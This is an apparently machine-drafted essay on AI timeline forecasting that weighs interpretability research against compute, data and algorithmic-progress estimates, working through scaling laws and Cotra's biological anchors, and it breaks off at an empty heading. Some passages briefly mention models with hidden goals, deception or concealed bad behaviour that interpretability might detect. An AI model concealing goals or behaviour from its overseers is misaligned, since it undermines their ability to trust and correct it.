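# Forecasting AI Timelines: Studying Network Internals or Refining Compute and Data Estimates

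## What a timeline forecast needs to know

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated level of capability or impact. Some forecasters aim at transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Others ask when machines will outperform people at every task, or when they will take over all human labour. The choice of target can shift the forecast by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The survey's median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

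A researcher with a year to improve such a forecast could work on input estimates, which cover how much computing power, data and algorithmic improvement goes into AI systems and how fast each will grow. Or they could study the internals of today's networks, meaning what a trained network represents and computes between its input and output, in the hope of learning what current methods can and cannot produce. These two kinds of work inform different parts of a forecast.

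### Distance, speed and reach

A forecaster who reasons from inputs needs to know how many resources training the AI in question would take, how fast those resources are growing, and whether current methods could produce that AI at any scale.

Existing models put most of their effort into the questions about requirements and growth. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model, which Karnofsky summarises in *Forecasting transformative AI*, asks when developers could afford to train a roughly brain-sized network on the hardest tasks people do. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, treats a related problem as distance divided by speed. He wanted to know how long the world would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess for the distance was four orders of magnitude (an order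 of magnitude is a factor of ten) of extra "effective compute", a measure explained below. In the simplest version of his calculation that quantity grows by half an order of magnitude a year, so the crossing takes eight years. But he thought anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible, and at the same speed that means anything from two years to sixteen. (His full model has a median of about three years, partly because it lets AI speed up the research.)

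This arithmetic does not establish whether current methods can produce human-level AI. Davidson openly assumes that, with the ideas and algorithms of 2020, some amount of compute would have been enough to train AI that performs nearly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. Karnofsky reports that the most common reason he hears for thinking Cotra's model is too aggressive is that this assumption is wrong. On that view, trial-and-error training with modern methods may never produce everything people can do, however large the network. Karnofsky would not bet on that view, but he accepts that it may be right. Sarma and colleagues call the issue the capability crux, a crux being a question whose answer would change someone's forecast, and they consider it arguably the central disagreement in the field.

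A formula shows how the parts fit together:

P(t) = s · F(t) + (1 − s) · G(t)

Here P(t) is the chance that the target arrives by year t, and s is the chance that current methods suffice at some scale. F(t) is the chance of arrival by year t if they do suffice, and G(t) is the chance if they do not and someone has to find a new approach first. As an invented example, if F is 60% and G is 10% for some future year, the forecast is 35% when s is 50% and 55% when s is 90%. If s stays at 50% but better input estimates raise F from 60% to 80%, the forecast rises from 35% to 45%.

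Measuring inputs improves the estimate of F, mostly by refining the growth rate. The same kind of work usually produces estimates of the requirement. Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model*, for instance, combines a compute requirement with projections of investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress. Research on internals is mainly meant to estimate s, though it might also change the estimate of the requirement if it revealed that some ability needs far more or far less training than forecasters assume. Neither programme would help much in estimating G, which depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. The formula doesn't show which programme is the better use of a year, because that depends on how much each could change the estimate of its own term.

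### Compute, data and algorithms

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is the best measured of the inputs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these inputs, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. The growth comes from running more chips in parallel, training for longer and buying better chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* describes the story of AI progress in general as "dominated by scale".

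Data means the text, images and other examples on which developers train a network. It is hard to count separately from compute and algorithms. A larger dataset takes more compute to process, so the compute figure already partly reflects the quantity of data. Forecasters often count its quality under "algorithms". Davidson leaves data out of his model and lists this among the model's limitations.

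Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, collects three similar estimates. Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a gain of about three times a year, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about four.

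Effective compute joins the two kinds of growth in one number. It is physical training compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a base year. If compute grows fivefold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. In orders of magnitude the rates add instead of multiplying:

log₁₀ 5 + log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.70 + 0.48 ≈ 1.2 orders of magnitude a year

At that pace a gap of four orders of magnitude takes about three and a half years to cross.

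The threefold figure is much less certain than the fivefold one, despite the agreement above. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI newsletter post that gives its author's views rather than the organisation's, reviews published estimates ranging from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Its best guess, once all training is included, is tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. If that interval replaces the threefold figure, effective compute grows by 1.0 to 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, and the same gap takes anywhere from four years to less than two.

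There is also a difficulty with multiplying the two factors at all. Doing so assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and some do not. The post describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. So some of what looks like a stream of new algorithms may be the growing payoff from a few old ones as training runs get larger. If so, a slowdown in compute would slow measured algorithmic progress too, and a forecast that treats the two as independent would miss it. (The experiment itself stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, far below the scale of frontier training, so how much this matters there is uncertain.)

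### What a scaling law predicts

Effective compute is useful to a forecaster only if increasing it reliably improves models. The main evidence that it does comes from scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or compute.

The error in question is specific. In its main phase of training, called pretraining, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a long run of text. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Confident correct predictions make it small. A common form of scaling law for compute is

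L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is training compute, L₀ is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to existing training runs. In words, each multiplication of compute by the same factor removes the same fraction of the avoidable error. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the avoidable error, and the next tenfold increase would remove about 11% of what remained. Sarma and colleagues credit the relationship to work by Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, which Hoffmann and colleagues refined in 2022, and note that it has held over several orders of magnitude.

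But L is a poor guide to particular abilities because it is an average over every kind of text. If a skill matters for one token in ten thousand, and acquiring it lowers the loss on those tokens by 3, the average falls by only 0.0003. Nobody would notice that drop on a curve, and even if they did, they would not know which skill had caused it.

Performance on actual tasks scales less predictably than the loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) separates tasks where performance closely follows the loss from those where it gets worse as models grow, rises and falls, shows no trend, or improves too noisily for a fitted line to mean much. Realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup can change the relationship enough that the formula no longer fits. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding by Lourie and colleagues that as few as 39% of tasks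 scale reliably. Part of the problem, according to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), is that on some tasks the smaller models all perform alike, so there is no trend to extrapolate. A better metric helps but does not remove the problem.

Loss is still informative about ability. *Small-Scale Experiments* also reports that models pretrained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. This gives a forecaster a good way to tell when two models are equivalent. But a timeline forecast is about models with a loss nobody has yet reached, and the finding doesn't show what those models could do.

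### Looking inside a network

A neural network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed afterwards. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights, layer by layer, as it turns a particular input into an output. Anyone with access to the network can read all of these numbers, but it is hard to know what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer them into parts that a person can understand and test.

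A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for features instead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in the space of activations that predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. The simplest case is a direction. If h is the list of activations at some layer and φ is a direction that stands for "blue", the product φᵀh measures how strongly "blue" is present. Not every concept is represented by a direction, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

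A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example in language models is the induction circuit, which consists of two attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text). Together, the heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

Much of the evidence about features comes from probes, which are small classifiers that researchers train on a network's activations to predict some property, such as whether a passage mentions a colour. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. To find out whether it does, researchers delete the direction that represents the property, strengthen it, or replace it with activations from a different input, and then check whether the output changes as they predicted.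 If they suppress the direction for "blue" and the network still produces blue-related words as before, then their hypothesis about that direction is probably wrong, or else the network has another route to the same answer.

That last possibility is a serious concern for forecasting. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that mechanistic explanations are often incomplete, catching one causal pathway and missing others. They also argue that behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present, so verifying its absence requires mechanistic methods. Both points seem right, but together they mean that a partial account of a network is weak evidence that the network cannot do something. The scales also differ, since most current methods for finding circuits explain how a network produces one token, whereas the targets of timeline forecasts involve work that takes people days or months.

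### What counts as understanding a network

People who say forecasters should understand networks better may have different kinds of research in mind. Interpretability, as just described, usually starts from a trained model and works out what it has learned. The mathematical theory of learning starts from a network's design, data and training procedure, and tries to derive what the network can represent or will learn. Such theory has affected expectations about AI before. In 1969 Minsky and Papert worked out which functions particular network designs could and could not represent, and Barez and colleagues note that these results contributed to a temporary decline in neural-network research. Some current work falls between theory and interpretability, tracking a network during training in the hope of anticipating its abilities before deployment.

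Behavioural testing compares a model's inputs with its outputs without examining what happens in between. It includes benchmarks and the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It also includes scaling laws, despite their mathematical form, because loss measures outputs. Only interpretability and learning theory concern internals.

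Forecasting is a recognised aim of interpretability, though not its main one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson et al., 2025) lists predicting when a model might learn specific abilities among the field's goals, and says the field still has a long way to go on most of them.

Those who favor studying network internals argue that the largest uncertainty in a timeline forecast is what current methods can learn to do, which measurements of compute and data don't reveal. They think that understanding how networks develop their abilities would change forecasts more than a slightly more precise estimate of compute growth.

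Those who favor refining compute and data estimates argue that compute, data and algorithmic progress are measurable and have tracked the growth of AI capabilities closely enough to extrapolate from. They say that studying network internals has so far explained abilities only after networks had them.

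## The arguments for and against looking inside networks

The case for studying internals, as a way to improve timeline forecasts, runs as follows:

- P1: Forecasters disagree mainly about whether current methods can produce human-level AI at any scale.
- P2: The answer depends on what networks learn to compute, and on how this changes as networks grow.
- P3: Researchers can find that out by studying internals.
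- Conclusion: Studying internals would improve forecasts more than refining input estimates would.

P1 has some support from Sarma and colleagues and from Karnofsky, but they offer informed impressions rather than measurements. P2 looks close to a truism. Most of the dispute is about P3 and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Even if all three premises are true, the research must also succeed soon enough and cheaply enough to be more useful than another year of measuring inputs.

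### Laws for extrapolation

Neel Nanda's *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022) contains an early statement of P3. Nanda, then an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, collected 19 arguments he had heard for why interpretability would reduce existential risk from AI. One is "better prediction of future systems". Interpretability might uncover principles of how machine-learning systems work and change with scale, which Nanda compares to scientific laws. Researchers could then extrapolate from current systems to future ones, much as they already do with scaling laws. His example is the induction circuit, whose abrupt appearance during training suggests that models can gain an ability quickly. The list also includes forecasting discontinuities as a separate argument. Someone who understood a network's internals could estimate how likely a sudden jump was, and might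 catch one during training.

Forecasters can use a scaling law to predict a network's average error. With the kind of law Nanda hopes for, they could also predict which abilities come with that error, and perhaps at what scale a network acquires an operation that some kind of work requires. Nanda didn't claim to have such a law. He described his thoughts as early-stage and wrote the post in one to three hours. When a small discussion group rated the 19 arguments, better prediction came seventh and forecasting discontinuities eleventh, though he warned readers not to take the ratings seriously.

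Most of Nanda's list concerns how a model behaves or what it values. It includes checking a trained model for deception, improving the feedback that people give during training, and helping regulators. Researchers could succeed at all of these without changing a timeline forecast. For example, proof that a model has no hidden goals would not tell anyone when a much more capable model will arrive. Even people who endorse "better prediction" may not mean predicting capabilities. One reader of Nanda's list came to favour that item most strongly, but wanted interpretability to settle how AI systems form values and how they generalise from their training. The forecasting goal that Sharkey and colleagues set for the field is closer to what a forecaster needs.

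So evidence that interpretability is useful for safety counts for little here unless it also shows that interpretability can predict capabilities.

### Explaining jumps after they happen

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2023), a long post on an AI safety forum, makes the fullest case against the forecasting argument. Charbel-Raphaël, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, specifically names better prediction among the arguments for interpretability that he rejects.

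He starts with Nanda's own example, that models gain the induction ability suddenly. He argues that researchers learned this by testing behaviour, measuring the loss throughout training and checking whether the model could copy a random series of tokens. Interpretability added only that the induction circuit appeared at the same time. He doesn't see how this helps anyone extrapolate to a future system.

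Charbel-Raphaël seems right about what the behavioural tests could show on their own, but some commenters on his post thought he had missed the purpose of the internal evidence. One argued that many outsiders doubt that AI will soon surpass people because they aren't convinced that anything like reasoning happens inside current systems. On this view, the induction circuit matters because it is evidence of internal computation that resembles reasoning, and such evidence would become more important if researchers found more of it as models grew. Another commenter cited a network that was trained only to predict the next move in games of Othello but turned out to represent the state of the board. The commenter took this as a sign that language models are more capable than they might seem.

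This reply matters for timelines because someone who thinks language models only reproduce surface statistics will probably give a low value to s, the chance that current methods suffice. Finding that a network had built a model of what its data described should raise that value.

But people can interpret the same internals differently. Zach Furman, who also cited the Othello network in the discussion, explained that researchers had intervened on its board representation and confirmed that the network uses it to make predictions. He allowed, though, that the network might, in theory, build that representation with something like a large lookup table. Another commenter later noted an analysis that had found a collection of heuristics in the network and no clean algorithm. These findings are compatible, so an optimist can cite the board representation and a sceptic the heuristics without either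 changing their forecast. For such evidence to change their forecasts, they would need to agree beforehand on which internal computations amount to reasoning and why a network without them couldn't do the work in question.

Charbel-Raphaël's next objection is that interpretability nearly always explains phenomena that researchers have already discovered. For example, they first observed grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to generalise long after memorising its training examples, and only then looked inside for the cause. He asks readers for counterexamples and adds that research on networks designed to be interpretable from the start has not predicted future systems either.

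Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, thought this was the wrong way to judge new science. In his reply to Charbel-Raphaël, he argued that breakthroughs open up possibilities that are hard to imagine beforehand. Nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical benefits. Ngo called interpretability the clear best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning and thought this was enough to recommend it, though he agreed that too many junior researchers were probably working on it. Charbel-Raphaël answered that the argument proves too much, and that the only way to judge a research direction is to examine its particular difficulties. Ngo replied that interpretability has the signs to look for, which are deep problems, fascinating phenomena and rapid feedback from reality. Nanda later wrote that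 he largely agreed with Ngo.

Ngo makes a good case for having a field that studies network internals, but the case is much weaker as advice to forecasters, who need results before transformative AI arrives. If interpretability takes fifteen years to yield useful laws, those laws could improve forecasts for decades if transformative AI is forty years away, but they will come too late if it is ten years away. Ngo's argument is therefore more useful to people who already expect AI to take a long time than to those who think the question is urgent.

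Another commenter replied more modestly that nobody claims present interpretability can predict future systems, so showing that it can't is no objection to what a mature version might do. That is fair, but it makes the case for studying internals depend on a second forecast, about progress in interpretability, which may be as uncertain as the forecast of AI timelines.

### How complete an explanation would have to be

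Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in a comment on Charbel-Raphaël's post that mechanistic interpretability probably has to achieve very ambitious goals to be useful. He proposed that researchers should understand almost any randomly chosen part of a model well enough to account for 90% of what training put into it. Roughly, this means they could use their understanding to build an AI that performs as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute.

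The scaling law from the previous section shows how demanding this is. If replacing the network with the explanation multiplies the avoidable error by r, the result performs like a model trained on a fraction f of the original compute, where

f = r^(−1/b)

If b is again 0.05, for illustration, an explanation that raises the avoidable error by 10% is equivalent to a model trained on only about 15% of the compute. To reach Greenblatt's 90%, the explanation could raise the avoidable error by no more than about 0.5%. Greenblatt judged in 2023 that explanations typically performed worse than far smaller models, even when researchers had picked the easiest parts to explain. He also estimated that a full account of a trillion-parameter model would run to at least 100 million words, or about 200,000 pages.

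Greenblatt was mainly thinking about whether a model is deceptive, but his standard may matter even more for forecasting, because a forecaster wants to know what the latest increase in scale added. At the growth rate of 1.2 orders of magnitude a year used earlier, compute grows from 15% of a model's total to the full amount in about eight months. An explanation with 10% more avoidable error could leave out everything added in that time.

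A forecaster may not need a complete explanation of the network if some operation is both necessary for the work in question and easy to recognise. Keeping track of a plan over a long task might be one such operation. The forecaster would then have to show that the network can't get the same result without it.

### What the research literature can and can't tell a forecaster

Charbel-Raphaël also thinks forecasters have better sources than network internals. To see what future systems will look like, he recommends reading the papers from NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference, and looking at projects such as AutoGPT, a program that has a language model set itself tasks and carry them out. Failing that, he suggests subscribing to DeepMind's news feed. He gives the example of DALL-E 2, an image generator that couldn't spell words in its pictures. Two months later another generator,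 Imagen, could, and nobody had needed to look inside either of them.

The example shows how quickly a new system can settle a question about an old one's limits. During those two months, though, an observer couldn't tell from the pictures alone whether the spelling mistakes came from a limit of image generators in general or from some feature of DALL-E 2. Knowing the mechanism behind the mistakes might have settled it. A reader of the current literature is well placed to guess what developers will release in the next year or two. But papers mostly report what people have tried, so they help less with P1's question of whether current methods will stop working short of human-level performance.

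AutoGPT raises a difficulty for P2, because some of what an AI system can do comes from outside its network. Charbel-Raphaël borrows the example of a system that cooks from a recipe book. Nobody could explain the meal from the network alone, and the same goes for the work of a model that keeps notes, runs code or divides tasks among copies of itself. P2 should therefore refer to what networks can do together with such tools. Internals would still be relevant, since the network has to use the tools competently, but even a perfect account of the internals would leave out part of the system whose arrival forecasters are trying to predict.

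A more general argument for putting measurement first appears in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on Stanford University's website. It describes the view that AI is an engineering discipline, and that at this early stage it is easier to gather evidence in a messy way than to stop and derive deeper theories. The essay calls this a "wait and see" position and accepts that caution about over-investing in interpretability may be reasonable, but adds that anyone who holds this view should hope that somebody else is willing to bet on interpretability. This is sensible advice for a field with thousands of researchers, who can divide the work, but it doesn't help a forecaster who has one year to work and wants to know which approach has too few researchers.

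### What Charbel-Raphaël changed his mind about

More than a year after publishing the critique, Charbel-Raphaël reviewed its claims. His view on forecasting had barely changed, and he was more than 90% confident that he had been correct. He wrote that, to his knowledge, interpretability still hadn't reliably predicted future systems. The review dates from around the start of 2025, so it doesn't cover later work.

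He did become more optimistic about the field as a whole, mainly because sparse autoencoders worked surprisingly well. These small auxiliary networks rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long learned list. He also admitted that he had dismissed the scientific value of understanding how models work. He thus conceded part of Ngo's argument, but not the part about prediction.

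One result that Charbel-Raphaël praised is close to a counterexample to his complaint that interpretability only explains what people already know. Schut and colleagues found concepts inside AlphaZero, a chess-playing system, that were new to skilled players and helped them play better. He regards the work as detailed behavioural analysis guided by internals. However, the study identified concepts that AlphaZero had already learned. It did not predict what a future system would learn, which a timeline forecast requires.

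Charbel-Raphaël's remaining doubts about sparse autoencoders also apply to forecasting. He cites a case in which the features recovered only 65% of the variance in the activations, so they missed much of the information there. And if researchers train the autoencoder on text that never triggers some behaviour, the feature responsible for it may not show up. He was worried about hidden bad behaviour, but forecasters could miss hidden abilities for the same reasons.

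### Is theory a more direct route?

Someone could accept P1 and P2 and still think that interpretability is the wrong way to study what networks learn. Interstice, a commenter on Charbel-Raphaël's post, argued that if the goal is a principled understanding of deep learning, working on that directly is probably more effective than doing interpretability and hoping that the understanding emerges as a side effect.

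The main example was the neural tangent kernel, a mathematical approximation that treats a very wide network as if its features were fixed from the start and training only changed how much weight each one gets. This lets theorists characterise the solution that training will reach. Interpretability would then have a supporting role. If the kernel explained 80% of a model's behaviour, researchers would look inside the model to find what caused the other 20%.

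Ngo disagreed that this was more direct. A general theory of deep learning has to connect networks to the real world, and he didn't think the kernel could help much with that. He said that statistical learning theory, an older body of mathematics about how well models should perform on new data, had been worse than useless for predicting the success of deep networks. He had more hope for work like that of Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick, who tie the success of neural networks to properties of the world such as symmetry and locality. Furman added that the kernel can't explain the Othello network well, because the network develops a representation of the board during training, which a theory with fixed features rules out. interstice accepted that the kernel could be at best a provisional theory, and listed several rivals that allow features to change.

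Ngo then asked whether anyone had used the kernel to explain why language models can do one real-world task and not another. interstice didn't think so, but said the same was true of other theories and of most interpretability work, possibly all of it. interstice thought the kernel differed in offering a clear path to such an explanation, because theorists could analyse which functions a transformer's kernel can learn, though they hadn't bothered to.

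This exchange is more informative about P3 than the general arguments about basic science are. To estimate s, a forecaster needs to know why current methods produce some abilities and not others. In 2023 an advocate of theory knew of almost no work in either programme that had explained this for even one pair of real tasks. Support for interpretability doesn't have to depend on such explanations. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who defended the field in the same discussion, valued it mainly as a source of new tools for making AI safe. He said he liked principled understanding of deep learning, but wouldn't be doing basic interpretability research if that were his goal.

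### Whether findings carry over to later networks

The argument for studying internals is weakest where it moves from current models to future ones. Even if interpretability explained why today's models fail at some task, timeline forecasts are about models that nobody has trained yet and that developers may train differently. Leo Gao, who supports some interpretability research because it helps clarify concepts, wrote in the same discussion that future models won't necessarily have internal structures analogous to those of current ones.

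How far a finding should move a forecast depends heavily on whether it carries over to later networks. In the invented example, F is 60%, G is 10% and s is 50%, so the forecast is 35%. Suppose researchers find some operation inside current networks, and that they had an 80% chance of finding it if current methods suffice and a 20% chance if they don't. If the finding is certain to carry over, s rises to 80% and the forecast to 50%. If there is only an even chance that it carries over, and it is otherwise uninformative (equally likely whether or not current methods suffice), s rises to 65% and the forecast to about 43%. With a one-in-ten chance, the year of research raises the forecast by less than two percentage points, to less than 37%.

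Researchers can be most confident that a finding will carry over to a larger network with the same design and training, because they can check whether it holds across existing models of different sizes. It is harder to be confident when developers add a new stage of training or replace the architecture. Advocates of interpretability can cite the universality hypothesis, the idea that different networks trained on similar data tend to learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, findings about one network would apply to some extent to its successors. But the hypothesis is limited to networks with similar training, so it does not cover successors that are trained differently.

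Findings that a network performs an operation also carry over to later networks better than findings that it doesn't. Evidence that a current network plans ahead permanently establishes that current methods can produce planning, but the next network might plan ahead even if the current one doesn't. This weakens the case for studying internals, because behavioural tests can already show that an ability is present, usually with less effort. Internals matter most for showing that an ability is absent, and forecasters can rely less on that kind of finding when the next model comes out.

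Theory has an advantage here because a proof about what a design can represent covers every network of that design, including those that don't exist yet. Minsky and Papert proved such results for the designs they analysed. Their results also show the risk of relying on such proofs, since developers can respond to a proven limit by changing the design. Interpretability might even encourage such changes, and *quick takes on ai is easy to control* predicts that understanding internals would first reveal ways to make architectures more capable.

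Input estimates share this problem, since a scaling law also describes models that already exist, and a change in training can alter its constants. Eliezer Yudkowsky has long made a related objection to compute-based forecasts, that future AI will not use computation the way present systems do. But forecasters can count floating-point operations the same way in any architecture, whereas a circuit found in one architecture may have no counterpart in the next. Measured algorithmic progress also includes the effect of new designs without anyone having to understand them.

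### Findings that would support each side

Advocates of studying internals could answer most of these objections with a successful prediction. Before a large training run, researchers would use the internals of smaller models to predict an ability that the new model will gain and roughly how much compute it will take. They would publish this alongside a prediction that used only loss curves and benchmark scores. If the predictions based on internals were more accurate across many abilities and several generations of models, P3 would have real support. Predictions of failure would be especially valuable. If researchers predicted that a certain kind of training would not produce some ability at any scale, gave a reason based on internals, and were still right after developers had increased compute a hundredfold, forecasters who believe that current methods suffice would have to take the result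 seriously.

Shah likes to apply interpretability to practical tasks because researchers who don't understand what is going on will fail at them. Forecasting abilities in advance would expose a lack of understanding in the same way, which suggests another reason to favour such tests. A researcher who explains a jump after it has happened can keep adjusting the explanation until it fits.

The case for refining compute and data estimates would strengthen if forecasts based on compute and benchmarks kept getting the order and timing of new abilities roughly right, and adding information about network internals did not improve them. It would also strengthen if researchers found that networks with the same ability often compute it in unrelated ways, because studying one network would then reveal little about how others work.

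## How a forecast is built from compute, and where one went wrong

The best-known forecast built from inputs is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody could afford it. Cotra released it as a work-in-progress draft that did not represent the view of her employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and explained it at length on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP the next year. The forecast is now six years old, which is long enough to check some of its parts against events. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compared its assumptions with what has happened since.

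### From a brain to a training run

Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. She then asked when a developer could afford to train a single network that would have this effect once people had copied it and used it everywhere. Rose Hadshar, in a post for the Forecasting Research Institute, therefore describes the forecast's output as the probability that the required compute is attainable in a given year. Transformative AI could arrive earlier if a group of specialised systems had the same effect first, or later if developers had the compute but lacked suitable data and training environments.

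The condition for affordability is

D(t) · q(t) · A(t) ≥ R

where D(t) is the number of dollars a developer will spend on one training run in year t, q(t) is the number of FLOP a dollar buys, and A(t) is the gain from algorithmic progress since 2020. Their product is effective compute. R is the compute that the training run would have taken with the algorithms of 2020. Nobody can measure R directly, so Cotra used quantities from biology as reference points, or anchors.

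Cotra began with the brain, drawing on her colleague Joe Carlsmith's investigation of how powerful a computer would have to be to run the brain's "software" at human speed, if someone had that software. The central estimate is based on synapses, the connections between neurons. A synapse fires about once a second, and each firing does roughly the work of one to ten floating-point operations (FLOP). Cotra's round figure for the whole brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Neurons also do some processing, but synapses outnumber them about a thousand to one, so the neurons' processing would exceed that of the synapses only if each neuron did more work than a thousand synapses.

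The usual objection is that the brain is so mysterious that it must contain a lot of computation nobody has noticed. Carlsmith considered many places where that computation might be and found most of them implausible. The estimate is still uncertain by a couple of orders of magnitude, and Cotra told Filan that it was the most important number in the model because every anchor uses it.

Cotra thought a transformative network could be somewhat less capable than a person, which might reduce the compute needed to run it by a factor of ten. But things people design tend to be worse than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for example, have fewer megapixels than eyes and cost more to make. She guessed that this would raise the compute needed by a factor of about a hundred. Together, the two adjustments put her median estimate at ten times the brain's compute, or about 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

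The simplest anchor skips the size of the network and adds up the computation that a brain does while its owner grows up. Thirty years is about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds, so

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

This is the lifetime anchor. By Alexander's figures, GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, so the lifetime sum is only ten times larger. If that sum were the right estimate of R, transformative AI would already have been cheap to train. Cotra doubted this because networks had always needed far more experience than people to learn the same task. Even for this anchor, the median requirement in her report was about 10²⁸ FLOP.

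The evolution anchor is at the other end. A baby's brain comes with a learning algorithm that took evolution a very long time to produce, and developers might have to repeat that whole process. Cotra therefore estimated the computation done by every ancestor with neurons over about 1.2 billion years. Her median was 10⁴¹ FLOP, about what three billion human brains would do in that time.

The genome anchor lies between them. It is based on a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. Those parameters would specify how a baby-like system develops. Developers would still have to search for the right parameters, but could do so as efficiently as in ordinary machine learning. Cotra gave this anchor little weight because attempts at this sort of two-stage learning hadn't worked very well.

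### How long a network must act before it learns anything

Cotra's remaining three anchors carry most of the argument. They assume that developers train a roughly brain-sized network by ordinary means, and they extrapolate the cost from existing networks. A larger network has more parameters to set and therefore needs more data points. The cost is then

R = c · n · h

where c is the network's computation per second, n is the number of data points, and h is the effective horizon length, meaning how many seconds the network must act before it gets one useful training signal.

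The difficulty is deciding what counts as a data point. For a language model, it can be a single word, since the model gets feedback on each prediction immediately. For a system learning the strategy game StarCraft, it might be a ten-minute game that ends in a win or a loss. A student who works on a mathematics problem for an hour before checking the answer gets one data point an hour. In evolution, each data point took until an animal reproduced or failed to.

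In round numbers, if c is 10¹⁶ and n is 10¹⁵, R is 10³¹ FLOP with a horizon of one second and 10³⁸ FLOP with a horizon of ten million seconds, or nearly four months. The network and the number of lessons stay the same, but each lesson takes ten million times as long in the second case. This is why Cotra's neural-network anchors run from roughly 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

A long horizon is different from a noisy signal. An image classifier that gets feedback on only half its answers has a noisy signal. It will need more images, but it can process them all in parallel, and Cotra was willing to assume that existing training runs already reflected this kind of noise. Making a pot of coffee has a longer horizon, even with perfect feedback, because the system has to finish the whole sequence of steps before it receives feedback on whether it succeeded. Developers can shorten the horizon by rewarding each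 correct step, if they can work out what the correct steps are.

Cotra didn't think she could extrapolate the horizon from past systems, because it was growing. The settings that developers used for Atari games in 2015 implied a horizon of roughly seven seconds. By 2020, systems for StarCraft and Dota, both complex games, had horizons of five to ten minutes. She expected more realistic tasks to have even longer horizons, though she didn't know how much longer.

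Her report gave the following medians, along with assumptions about how quickly better algorithms would reduce each requirement and by how much in total.

| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 algorithms | Time for algorithms to halve it | Largest total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 3.5 years | 2 orders of magnitude |
| Short horizon | 10³¹ FLOP | 3 years | 2 orders of magnitude |
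| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 3 years | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 2 years | 3 orders of magnitude |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ FLOP | 2 years | 4 orders of magnitude |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 2 years | 5 orders of magnitude |

Each median sits in a wide distribution of its own, and the combined estimate of R spans about 22 orders of magnitude.

Cotra combined the anchors by weighting them, which she called the most subjective part of the exercise. She gave less weight to the lifetime and genome anchors, and to any possibility that would have made transformative AI very cheap already. She reasoned that if it had cost only $1 million, somebody would almost certainly have built it, but she couldn't tell whether anyone would have at $30 billion. People who expected transformative AI within about five years objected that this nearly ruled out their view in advance. When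 she instead weighted all six anchors equally, or used only the three neural-network anchors, the median barely changed, but equal weights made a big difference to the probability of arrival within five or ten years.

That left a 10% chance in 2020, falling to 3% by 2100, that none of the anchors would be enough. This is roughly 1 − s in the formula from the first section, so Cotra gave current methods about a 90% chance of being enough at some scale. Better evidence that they are enough could therefore have raised her forecast only slightly, while good evidence that they aren't could have cut it drastically.

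### From a requirement to a date

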